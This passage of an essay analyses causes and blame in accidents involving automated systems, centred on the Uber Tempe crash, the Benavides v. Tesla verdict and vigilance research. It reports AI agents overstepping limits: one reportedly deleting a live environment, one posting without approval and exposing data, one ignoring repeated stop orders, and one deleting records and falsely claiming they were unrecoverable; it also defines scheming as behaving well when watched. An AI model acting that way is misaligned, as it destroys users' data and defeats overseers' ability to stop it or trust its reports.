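# Operator inattention and organisational failure as causes of accidents in AI-enabled systems

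## What counts as a cause, shown on the 2018 Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group of the ride-hailing company Uber, which was testing its own driving system on public streets. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she did not do so in time. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes the crash as the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle, and the later inquiries as among the most detailed public analyses of any failure of this kind.

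When an accident in an AI-enabled system hurts someone, the cause may lie with the machine that took over a human task, the person who still had to watch it, or the organisation that divided the work between them. An operator is anyone whose job is to monitor an automated system, approve its actions or take over from it. A safety driver is an operator, and so is an engineer who approves the commands of an AI agent, meaning an AI model that takes many steps with software tools towards a task, with little or no approval in between. The Tempe car was much simpler than today's agents, but its crash contains nearly every element of later disputes about causes, and investigators could measure most of them.

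### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually detailed because the car logged what its sensors detected and a camera inside filmed the operator. The car, a Volvo XC90 modified by Uber, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed.

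Uber's software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It put each object into a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It allowed for a person crossing away from a crosswalk only if it had steadily classed them as a pedestrian and could use their observed speed, and it never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian.

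| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator and car |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object; class "vehicle", not in the car's path | 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects it; class "other", standing still | |
| 4.2 | Class "vehicle", standing still | |
| 3.9 | Class "vehicle", moving along the next lane | Car comes out of a bend, 243 feet from the point of impact |
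| 3.8 to 2.7 | Class alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Class "bicycle", first standing still, then moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Class "other", standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | Class "bicycle", fully in the car's path; emergency; a one-second hold on braking begins | 43 mph |
| About 1 | | Operator looks back at the road |
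| 0.2 | Hold ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown | 40 mph |
| 0.02 | | Operator starts to steer left, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | | Operator brakes |

Because of design decisions, no system braked hard at any point. The XC90 came with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to recognise pedestrians, but both shut down whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two sets of radar were likely to interfere with each other, and that the brake module could not rank competing commands from the two systems.

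Uber's software could brake, within limits. If avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or a very abrupt onset of braking, the software treated the situation as an emergency and held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to act, though she got no alert when it began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent a collision when the second ran out, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. It relied on the operator to do anything more.

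The operator had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road, one lap earlier. Records from the streaming provider show a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been dealing with the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's data show no interaction.

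### The finding, and the two kinds of failure in it

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It found two other contributing factors. Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

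The criticism of Uber had several grounds. The division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager; its head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, also did that job. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's few checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. A simpler tablet allowed one person to do both jobs, so Uber could run more cars.

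Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, ordered these causes differently from the formal finding, which put the operator first and treated the company as a contributor. In remarks reported in IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he called the actions of both the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", the company's safety culture. The same investigation supports both orderings, and no fact about the crash settles which is right.

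Safety researchers use the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an error by someone at the controls, with immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness that earlier decisions have left in a system, harmless until something triggers it. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) distinguishes the two by who committed the failure and how long it took to have an impact. The operator's look at her phone was an active failure, and it had its effect within six seconds. The reduction to one operator, five months earlier, was a latent condition. So was the software's discarding of an object's past, which had been present through some 50,000 trips by Uber's cars along that route.

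The two kinds of cause are not always easy to separate. The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which would make it partly the product of a latent condition, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and people monitor reliable machines poorly. But in the same analysis the NTSB also called her longest glance a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction. The video shows her placing the phone in the console in Uber's garage, about 15 minutes before the drive began, so whatever complacency contributed, it did so before the trip.

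Latent conditions cause harm by weakening defences. A defence layer is a barrier, human or technical, that can stop an accident by itself. A technical control is a defence layer that takes the form of a built-in limit, such as a permission restriction, a monitor or an automatic stop. Volvo's emergency braking was a technical control. So was the rule that confined Uber's system to roads the company had already mapped, and this rule worked as intended. An attentive operator is a defence layer but not a technical control.

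Several safety layers are worth having because one may catch a hazard that another misses. If two layers each miss one hazard in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same hazard about once in ten thousand. This calculation doesn't hold if the layers depend on each other or on a shared condition. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or decision disables several layers together. A small one occurred in every Uber test drive, because engaging the driving system shut off both of Volvo's own warning and braking systems. The larger dependence came from Uber's planning. Its engineers could accept a one-second hold on the brakes because an operator would be watching, and its managers removed the colleague who might have kept her watching or noticed the hazard in her place. The NTSB's account gives a sensible reason for each decision, but each made safety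 depend more on her attention.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The usual way to decide whether something was a cause of an accident is to ask whether the accident would still have happened without it. This is the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but for" test. For most accidents the answer is a guess, but there are simulations and measurements for the Tempe crash, which makes it a good case for showing what the test can do.

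An attentive operator would have had Herzberg in view when the car came out of the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that such an operator could have stopped before reaching her by applying the brakes fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Because it was uncertain when Herzberg would first have been noticeable, the board estimated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to detect her and respond. It concluded that this would likely have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

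If Volvo's automatic braking had been switched on, the car might not have hit Herzberg even with the operator on her phone. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car missed her in 17, mostly because it slowed enough for her to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and the car was travelling at or slightly above 43 mph, the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. A closed-course trial by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, gives some independent support. Thatcham tested a standard Volvo of the same model at the same speed with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or lost much of its speed before hitting it.

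Better software would also have been enough, if Uber's simulation is right. In the simulation, a version from September 2018 classed the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This is weaker evidence, because the engineers who revised the software already knew about the crash. Macrae cites a police calculation that the pedestrian, Herzberg, would have cleared the car if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet, so starting slightly earlier would have saved her. Using the crosswalk 380 feet to the north would have saved her too.

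If any one of several barriers is enough to prevent an accident, the accident happens only when all of them fail. Each failure then passes the test for a cause, because the accident would not have happened without it. The test gives no basis for the percentages of responsibility that people often assign after a crash, since each failure was fully necessary.

The test can also miss a cause when another cause would have had much the same effect alone. Two rules kept Uber's software from braking just before the crash. If only the one-second hold were removed, the software still would not have braked hard at 1.2 seconds before impact, because the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision and the other rule forbade hard braking just to reduce the impact. If only that other rule were removed, the hold would have delayed braking until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to make much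 difference. Neither rule appears to matter when tested alone, yet without both, the car would have hit Herzberg at a lower speed. She may or may not have survived that impact, so the answer can depend on whether one asks about the collision or the death.

Organisational causes pose a different difficulty, because nobody can rerun the night with a better safety culture. A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg, or might have been busy with a laptop. Regular checks of the video might have stopped this operator from using her phone, or got her dismissed and put someone else in the seat. The NTSB thought that a second operator could have helped keep watch and reminded the first of her duties. That is a reasonable judgement, but the figure of 17 out of 20 at least comes from a model with stated assumptions. The test is easiest to apply to whatever happened last. An investigation that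 insisted on equally firm answers throughout would therefore tend to find fault with operators and software rather than managers, partly because their effects are easier to simulate.

### From cause to blame

An action can pass the counterfactual test without making anyone blameworthy. Herzberg's decision to cross passes it, as does Uber's decision to test in Arizona, which, according to Macrae, it chose partly for its limited regulation. Blame also requires a duty, some knowledge of the danger, and a realistic chance of acting otherwise. The operator had a duty to watch and knew that the rules forbade using a phone. The company also had a duty, and it had already caught 18 people breaking the same rule.

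The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" does not assign fault or blame, though the phrase may suggest that it does. Federal law also keeps NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages. The agency's job is to recommend changes, and all six of its recommendations after Tempe went to organisations: the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle licensing authorities, and Uber. The prosecutors who later charged the operator had to consider whether the operator had committed a crime.

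Knowing the outcome distorts these judgements. Appicharla describes how, in accident studies, hindsight bias leads people to exaggerate what those involved could have foreseen, and outcome bias leads them to judge a decision by its result. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", the sort of claim that is easy to make in hindsight. Uber's managers could have pointed to a fairly reassuring record, since 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved another vehicle hitting the test car.

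On this particular hazard, though, Landsberg's argument is stronger. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people. Yet the company's software did not properly allow for them. This evidence dates from before the crash, and its significance is clear without hindsight.

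### Three grades of machine fault

The terms so far do not fit the machine well. An active failure is an error by a person, and a latent condition results from people's earlier decisions. The Tempe software was mostly a latent condition, and that classification was adequate for a car in 2018. It may not be adequate for systems that choose their own steps towards a goal, so it helps to grade the ways their own conduct can go wrong.

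A system malfunctions when it fails to do its task correctly but does not knowingly cross a boundary. The Tempe crash was a malfunction because the system's task was to drive along a street without hitting anyone, and it failed to do that. The case is slightly awkward because the system logged no sensor or system fault during the trip, and its emergency braking followed the design exactly.

A machine overreaches when it crosses a boundary to complete the task it was given, despite signs that the boundary was there. A car would overreach if it detected a barrier across a closed road and drove round it to arrive on time. It would still be pursuing the passenger's goal, but by the wrong means. A machine schemes when it covertly pursues a goal other than the one it was given. A scheming car would drive impeccably while engineers were watching and use unobserved trips for a purpose nobody had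 given it. No one has suggested that the Tempe car did anything like this.

The grades matter because they call for different evidence and different repairs. A log of inputs and outputs will usually reveal a malfunction, which engineers can correct like any other defect. To establish overreach, an investigator has to show that the machine received an indication of the boundary. Scheming requires still more evidence, of both concealment and a different goal. It is the most serious of the three for anyone relying on operators, since a covert machine would be working against the operator monitoring it.

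"Deliberate" is a risky word here because it ordinarily describes minds, but a less demanding meaning is enough for studying accidents. In this sense, a machine crosses a boundary deliberately if information about the boundary reached it and its actions depended on that information. To check this, investigators can apply the counterfactual test to the machine's actions instead of the accident, repeating the task with the warning removed or reworded to see whether the actions change. An agent that goes straight ahead when the way is open, and goes around a barrier when it meets one, is responding to the barrier, whatever goes on inside it. If it acts the same in both cases, it either failed to register the barrier or registered it and gave it no weight, and investigators cannot tell which from the comparison alone.

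Language models offer one more kind of evidence, the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working. A mention of the boundary in the trace suggests that the model registered the sign. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a trace may not accurately reflect why the model acts.

By this standard, nothing the Tempe car did was deliberate. The closest it came was the second in which the software had identified an emergency but did not brake. Even then, it was following a rule that Uber's engineers had deliberately written beforehand, for reasons they could give.

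When an automated system does harm, there are four possible explanations, and parts of the Tempe record support each one. The operator may be the cause, because she had a duty to watch, was able to do it, and did something else. The design may be the cause, because it gave her the job of watching a machine that almost never required her to act, which few people can do well for long. The organisation may be the cause, because it removed one safeguard after another and did not check on those that remained. The machine's behaviour may be the cause, because an operator's distraction does no harm if the system does its task properly and stays within its limits.

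## The view that the operator is to blame

The main argument for blaming operators is that a person who agrees to watch a machine, knows what it cannot do and can stop it at any moment is responsible for looking away. This argument does not depend on any theory of organisations or software. Its proponents add that when a hazard appears, only the operator can still act, because the engineers and managers made their decisions months earlier and are not present.

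Another argument is practical. Operators who expect to answer for a lapse will take more care, and those who expect a manufacturer to pay for it may take less. Tesla (2025) argued in a court motion that any safety feature, even a seat belt, may embolden a few reckless drivers while it protects many careful ones. If courts make manufacturers pay for accidents caused by the reckless few, Tesla argued, manufacturers will drop such features and more people will die.

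### The Tempe operator in court

Arizona prosecutors applied this view to the Tempe crash. They declined to charge Uber and later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which according to ABC15 carried at least a year in prison. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction may drop to a misdemeanour if she completes probation.

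NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. But Uber had also given her the logging that a second employee used to do. Her lawyers argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". They also said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone, while a television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was neglecting the road to do another part of her job. The NTSB, however, found that her personal phone had distracted her.

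She accepted criminal responsibility for her own conduct by pleading guilty, so no jury had to choose between these accounts. Her plea does not show that Uber had none, and neither does the decision not to prosecute the company, which was not a finding about what it did.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court can divide fault, as a federal jury in Miami did in August 2025. The case concerned Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers within a lane and controls speed. The driver must watch the road while using it and is therefore an operator. The two sides agreed on most of the facts, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

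On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and was going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

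Most of the case against McGee came from his own admissions. He acknowledged that nothing had prevented him from acting, that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, and that he had known before the crash that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at a stop sign. About a minute before impact, the car had displayed an alert that it would not brake while he was overriding the cruise control. The parties agreed that he could have avoided the crash, or made it less severe, by doing what the system required of a driver. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot. After the verdict, Tesla argued that no car on sale anywhere in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

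The 23 "strikeouts" that McGee collected in three months of owning the car support both sides. The car imposed strikeouts for inattentive driving, and he often got round one by pulling over, putting the car into park and setting off again with Autopilot back on. Tesla can fairly argue that he ignored repeated warnings. But the strikeouts also gave Tesla evidence that its warnings were not working on him, and although the company recorded the misuse, it neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use of the system. On the final drive the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm about them and did not brake.

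Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). The jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog. McGee was not a defendant, because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled. Tesla's share of the compensation came to more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

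In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

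In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla on appeal, argues that because the jury found the driver primarily responsible, there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla. This doesn't follow, because the jury's percentages divide responsibility for one crash, whereas punitive damages depend on how bad a party's own conduct was. McGee's worse conduct doesn't make Tesla's any better. Tesla has a stronger argument against punitive damages. Florida law reserves them for manufacturers whose disregard for life is comparable to manslaughter, and Tesla says that a state appeals court rejected them in an earlier Autopilot case on nearly identical evidence. The punitive award may therefore be more likely to be overturned than the finding that Tesla was partly at fault.

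The argument also depends on who was harmed. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the claim came from the driver's side. The jury cleared Tesla, according to *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, an account by law professors on the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog. A driver who accepts a duty and ignores warnings has a weak claim against the manufacturer. Benavides Leon had accepted no duty and seen no warnings, so the argument from acceptance can show that McGee wronged her, but it does not rule out that Tesla did too.

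### User error at Amazon and Meta

Companies have made a similar argument when their own engineers were using AI agents. In December 2025 an outage hit Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* says company insiders told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, resolve a problem "without intervention". The agent reportedly deleted and re-created the environment it was working in, and the outage reportedly lasted 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* gives the same account.

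Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A misconfiguration is a technical control set up differently from what its owners intended or believed. Here, a role, or set of permissions, allowed too much. Amazon added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon did not address the reported deletion.

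According to Amazon, the person gave or used permissions that were too broad, and according to the newspaper, the agent made a destructive choice within them. A narrower role and a second person's approval were both missing, and Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only afterwards. "User error" is an odd name for this, because Amazon didn't say who had set up the role or when, and a faulty permission that does no harm until someone triggers it is a latent condition, whoever triggers it. The company had also set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use for the tool, according to Engadget, so the decision to use an agent was not entirely the engineers' own.

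Amazon's comparison with manual work is partly right, because the role's permissions would also have let a person delete the environment. As Gizmodo pointed out, however, no person did. Wide permissions make a bad action possible, but a person or system still has to choose it.

Amazon was more forthcoming about a separate incident in its retail business in March 2026. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error but conceded that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

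A very similar incident happened at Meta the same month. Mann reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that an agent's unapproved action had led to sensitive company and user data being exposed to Meta employees who had no right to see it. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer gave the question to an in-house agent for analysis. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to OODA Loop, the employee who had asked the question then acted on the answer, which was wrong. The data remained exposed for almost two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

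Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, that a disclaimer marked it as a bot, and that the employee knew this. The spokesperson told Futurism that nothing would have gone wrong if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". Researchers call the mistake Meta describes automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or on the lack of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself.

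The spokesperson's counterfactual claim is probably true, but Meta named only the check that a person had failed to make. It is equally true that the exposure would not have happened if the agent had been unable to post without approval, or if a control had stopped a single employee from opening that data to people who lacked permission to see it.

### Two users who were paying attention

If operators are to blame for accidents, careful operators should prevent harm. In 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin spent more than a week building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He wrote his main restrictions in capital letters, and the agent performed well for eight days. On the ninth it deleted 1,206 records of executives and generated about 4,000 fake user records. When Lemkin asked about recovery, it falsely told him the data was gone. This account comes from *When AI Agents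 Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay that relies on reporting by Fortune.

The other user, Summer Yue, was a director in AI safety at Meta. She gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped this instruction. When the agent began deleting messages in bulk, she repeatedly ordered it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she shut the program down by hand.

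Neither account is nearly as detailed as the NTSB's logs, so they are better evidence that such failures happen than of why they happen. Still, they show that an operator can supervise a system without having a control that works. In Tempe and Key Largo, Vasquez and McGee had working brakes and did not use them in time. Yue was watching and gave the order, but the control she used did nothing. Lemkin had put his limits in writing, but this did not restrict what the agent could do.

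A defender of this view can answer that both users made their mistake earlier, when they connected an agent to data they could not risk losing. This answer has some merit, particularly for Yue, who knew the field. But it blames the users for trusting the product at all, rather than for failing to watch it, and a company that sells an agent for building databases is in a weak position to blame its customers for trusting it.

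Huang's explanation is that users authorise a task, while the agent carries it out through many small operations, each of which may look reasonable. A record could contain 47 approvals by an attentive user and no sign of where the steps were leading. If Huang is right, the harm comes from the sequence of steps, so paying more attention to each one would not reliably help.

### Whether blame follows control

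The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how operators can take the blame when automated systems fail. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish argued that automation moves control from operators to designers and machines, but people still look for someone at the controls. They therefore blame the nearest human, who had little real control, and this protects the technology's reputation. Her main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

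The argument depends on how much control the operator really had, including enough time and information to act and a working way to stop the machine. McGee is a poor example because he had a clear view and his foot was on the accelerator, and the jury also held the manufacturer liable. Vasquez is a mixed example. The NTSB estimated that she had enough time to act, so she was not merely a scapegoat, but she was the only party convicted of a crime, and the company that had removed her colleague was not charged. Yue fits the argument best because she had the least effective control of the three and, according to Futurism, was widely mocked for her account of what had happened.

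The usual reply to Elish is that an operator's individual duty to pay attention helps prevent accidents. An attentive operator could well have prevented the crash at Tempe, and an operator who can always blame the system has less reason to stay attentive. Removing the duty would remove a safeguard that sometimes works when all the others have failed.

That is a good argument for keeping the duty. These cases give little support to the further claim that punishment makes operators more careful. Uber had dismissed operators for using phones, and Vasquez still had hers with her. McGee kept driving inattentively through 23 strikeouts. Neither case is a fair test of deterrence, though, because Uber seldom watched its footage and McGee could clear a strikeout by parking. Strict and reliable enforcement might have worked better on both drivers.

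Deterrence also applies to companies. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups warn that verdicts like the one in Florida will lead manufacturers to abandon new safety features. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagrees, arguing that liability gives manufacturers a reason to build safer products. Both sides assume that manufacturers respond to liability, probably more predictably than a driver reaching for his phone does. This makes it hard to argue that blame improves drivers' behaviour but can only harm companies.

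A duty for operators is compatible with a duty for companies. The Florida jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault and still held Tesla liable. Elish's argument is also consistent with blaming operators, provided the blame is in proportion to their control.

### What the operator should have seen

People who know the outcome find it difficult to judge that control fairly. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. This effect is called hindsight bias, and warning people to ignore the outcome does not reliably remove it.

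Anyone who watches the video of the Tempe operator knows when she needs to look up, but she did not know at the time. She knew the route well, and nothing on her earlier trips had indicated that this moment would be different. McGee's alerts were similarly weak warnings, because he had received a great many and, until April 2019, had apparently come to no harm by ignoring them. The last few chimes probably sounded to him like all the others, although a juror knows that they came just before he hit the Tahoe.

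One protection against hindsight is to ask whether the conduct would have been wrong if nobody had been hurt. By this test, Vasquez and McGee both acted wrongly. Vasquez looked down for a third of a test drive, which breached an operator's basic duty even while nothing was happening. McGee reached for a phone at 62 mph, which is dangerous whether or not a car is parked ahead.

The case against Meta's employee is much weaker on this test. The claim that the employee should have "known better" makes sense only in hindsight. Whether the employee should have doubted the advice beforehand depends on how often the tool had been wrong and whether colleagues normally checked its answers. If the tool was usually right and nobody checked, the employee did what everyone did and was unlucky.

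Manufacturers also object to being judged in hindsight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that hindsight should not turn a reasonable design into an unsafe one, and Florida law directs juries to judge a product by the state of knowledge when the company made it. This rule is sound, and operators deserve an equivalent, but it only protects people from being judged by knowledge that came later. McGee knew about his strikeouts before he set out that night, and Tesla had recorded his misuse of the system.

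## The view that the design makes operators inattentive

Vasquez and McGee both stopped watching machines that had driven them safely many times before. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, think most people would eventually do the same, because people are bad at watching a system that almost never fails, whatever their character. On this view, a designer who relies on such watching should expect lapses, and is at fault if the system is not safe when they happen.

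This view is a claim about people in general, so it is easier to test than a claim about what one driver deserved. Researchers can put willing participants in the operator's position, change the machine, and count what the participants miss. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, cites a list of four effects on people who supervise automation instead of doing the work: they notice fewer changes, trust the machine too much, lose track of what it is doing, and become less skilled. Automation bias is a related problem, although it also affects people who only take a machine's advice.

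### Long watches for rare signals

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to work out how long an airborne radar operator's shift should last. The job looked easy, but operators became worse at it as the hours passed. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) looks back on the test that Mackworth devised for British military personnel.

In one experiment, participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one equal step every second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. According to Shalev, there were 12 skips in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Performance dropped sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but a break at that point restored it completely. Psychologists call this decline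 in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also gave some participants a second task during a two-hour watch. One group had to listen for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but they improved sharply when the only message came, after an hour, urging them to try harder. Another group watched a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more signals there, but this made no difference. Shalev concludes that making people more aware of the task's purpose does not prevent the decrement.

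The telephone result gives some support to those who blame operators, because it shows that the participants could do better. However, they did so only when someone called, and an operator working alone may get no such call. Mackworth found that feedback and shorter watches also helped, and both depend on whoever organises the work.

Watching a pointer on a blank surface is duller than almost any real job, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly elsewhere. Teichner (1972) compared 37 vigilance studies that used simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people could detect the signal at the start and on the kind of signal. The decrement is therefore less of a fixed human limit, but this hardly weakens the case against designers, because they decide how conspicuous a signal will be. The decrement alone explains the Tempe crash poorly, because the car had been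 driving itself for less than half an hour, and complacency fits that case better.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Its two experiments varied the reliability of an automated monitor and measured how well people caught its failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did tracking and fuel management by hand while the monitor looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

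For some participants, the routine's reliability (the proportion of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For the others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than the variable-reliability group. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant.

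The participants could evidently see the failures when they looked for them. When they had other work to do, they attended to the jobs that needed it and relied on the routine for the rest. Some of the constant routines were unreliable throughout, so high reliability alone does not explain the problem. It seems that people form an opinion of a machine early and stop checking unless something gives them reason to revise it, as the alternating routine repeatedly did.

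Complacency is therefore different from the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth found in people who had nothing to do but watch. The simulator participants did well when they had nothing else to do, at least in sessions no longer than the half-hour for which Mackworth's participants could watch effectively. Many operators are prone to both problems, because they keep long watches and have other duties.

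This experiment is good evidence for the design thesis because the researchers chose how the machine behaved. If the groups were otherwise alike, the machine's behaviour caused the difference between them, not the participants' characters.

An operator's character still matters, though. Gawron describes a 2001 study in which Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 undergraduates a similar set of tasks, in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. The students had first filled in a 20-item questionnaire on their attitudes to automation, designed to measure how prone they were to complacency. Those who scored above the median did worse at both monitoring and tracking. This suggests that employers could reduce lapses by choosing operators carefully. But the scores also correlated with those on questionnaires about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts (0.71), and about boredom (0.60), so the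 students who did badly may simply have found it hard to concentrate on anything.

Critics also object that "complacency" is often just a name investigators give to a lapse afterwards. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and others, defines it partly as an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Before a failure, the same assumption would usually have seemed like normal confidence in the equipment.

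The crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet in the Everglades, near Miami, in December 1972 shows how loosely the label can be used. In the lecture *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens, a psychologist who has studied automation for decades, attributes the crash to over-reliance on the autopilot. Gawron gives it as an example of distraction by another task. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they suggest different fixes, and knowing that the crew missed something does not show which is better. Gawron also reports an analysis of 143 incidents from the reporting system between 1986 and 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. The analysts counted over-reliance on automation separately.

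The objection is a good reason to distrust the word "complacency" in accident reports, but it does not apply to the simulator experiment. Parasuraman and his colleagues compared people who had the same tasks but different experience of the machine, so they did not have to infer complacency from a single miss. An investigator who wants to call one operator complacent needs separate evidence of how often that operator checked. Video from inside the Tempe car provided this evidence, but few accidents have such a record.

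### Automation bias and the role of attention

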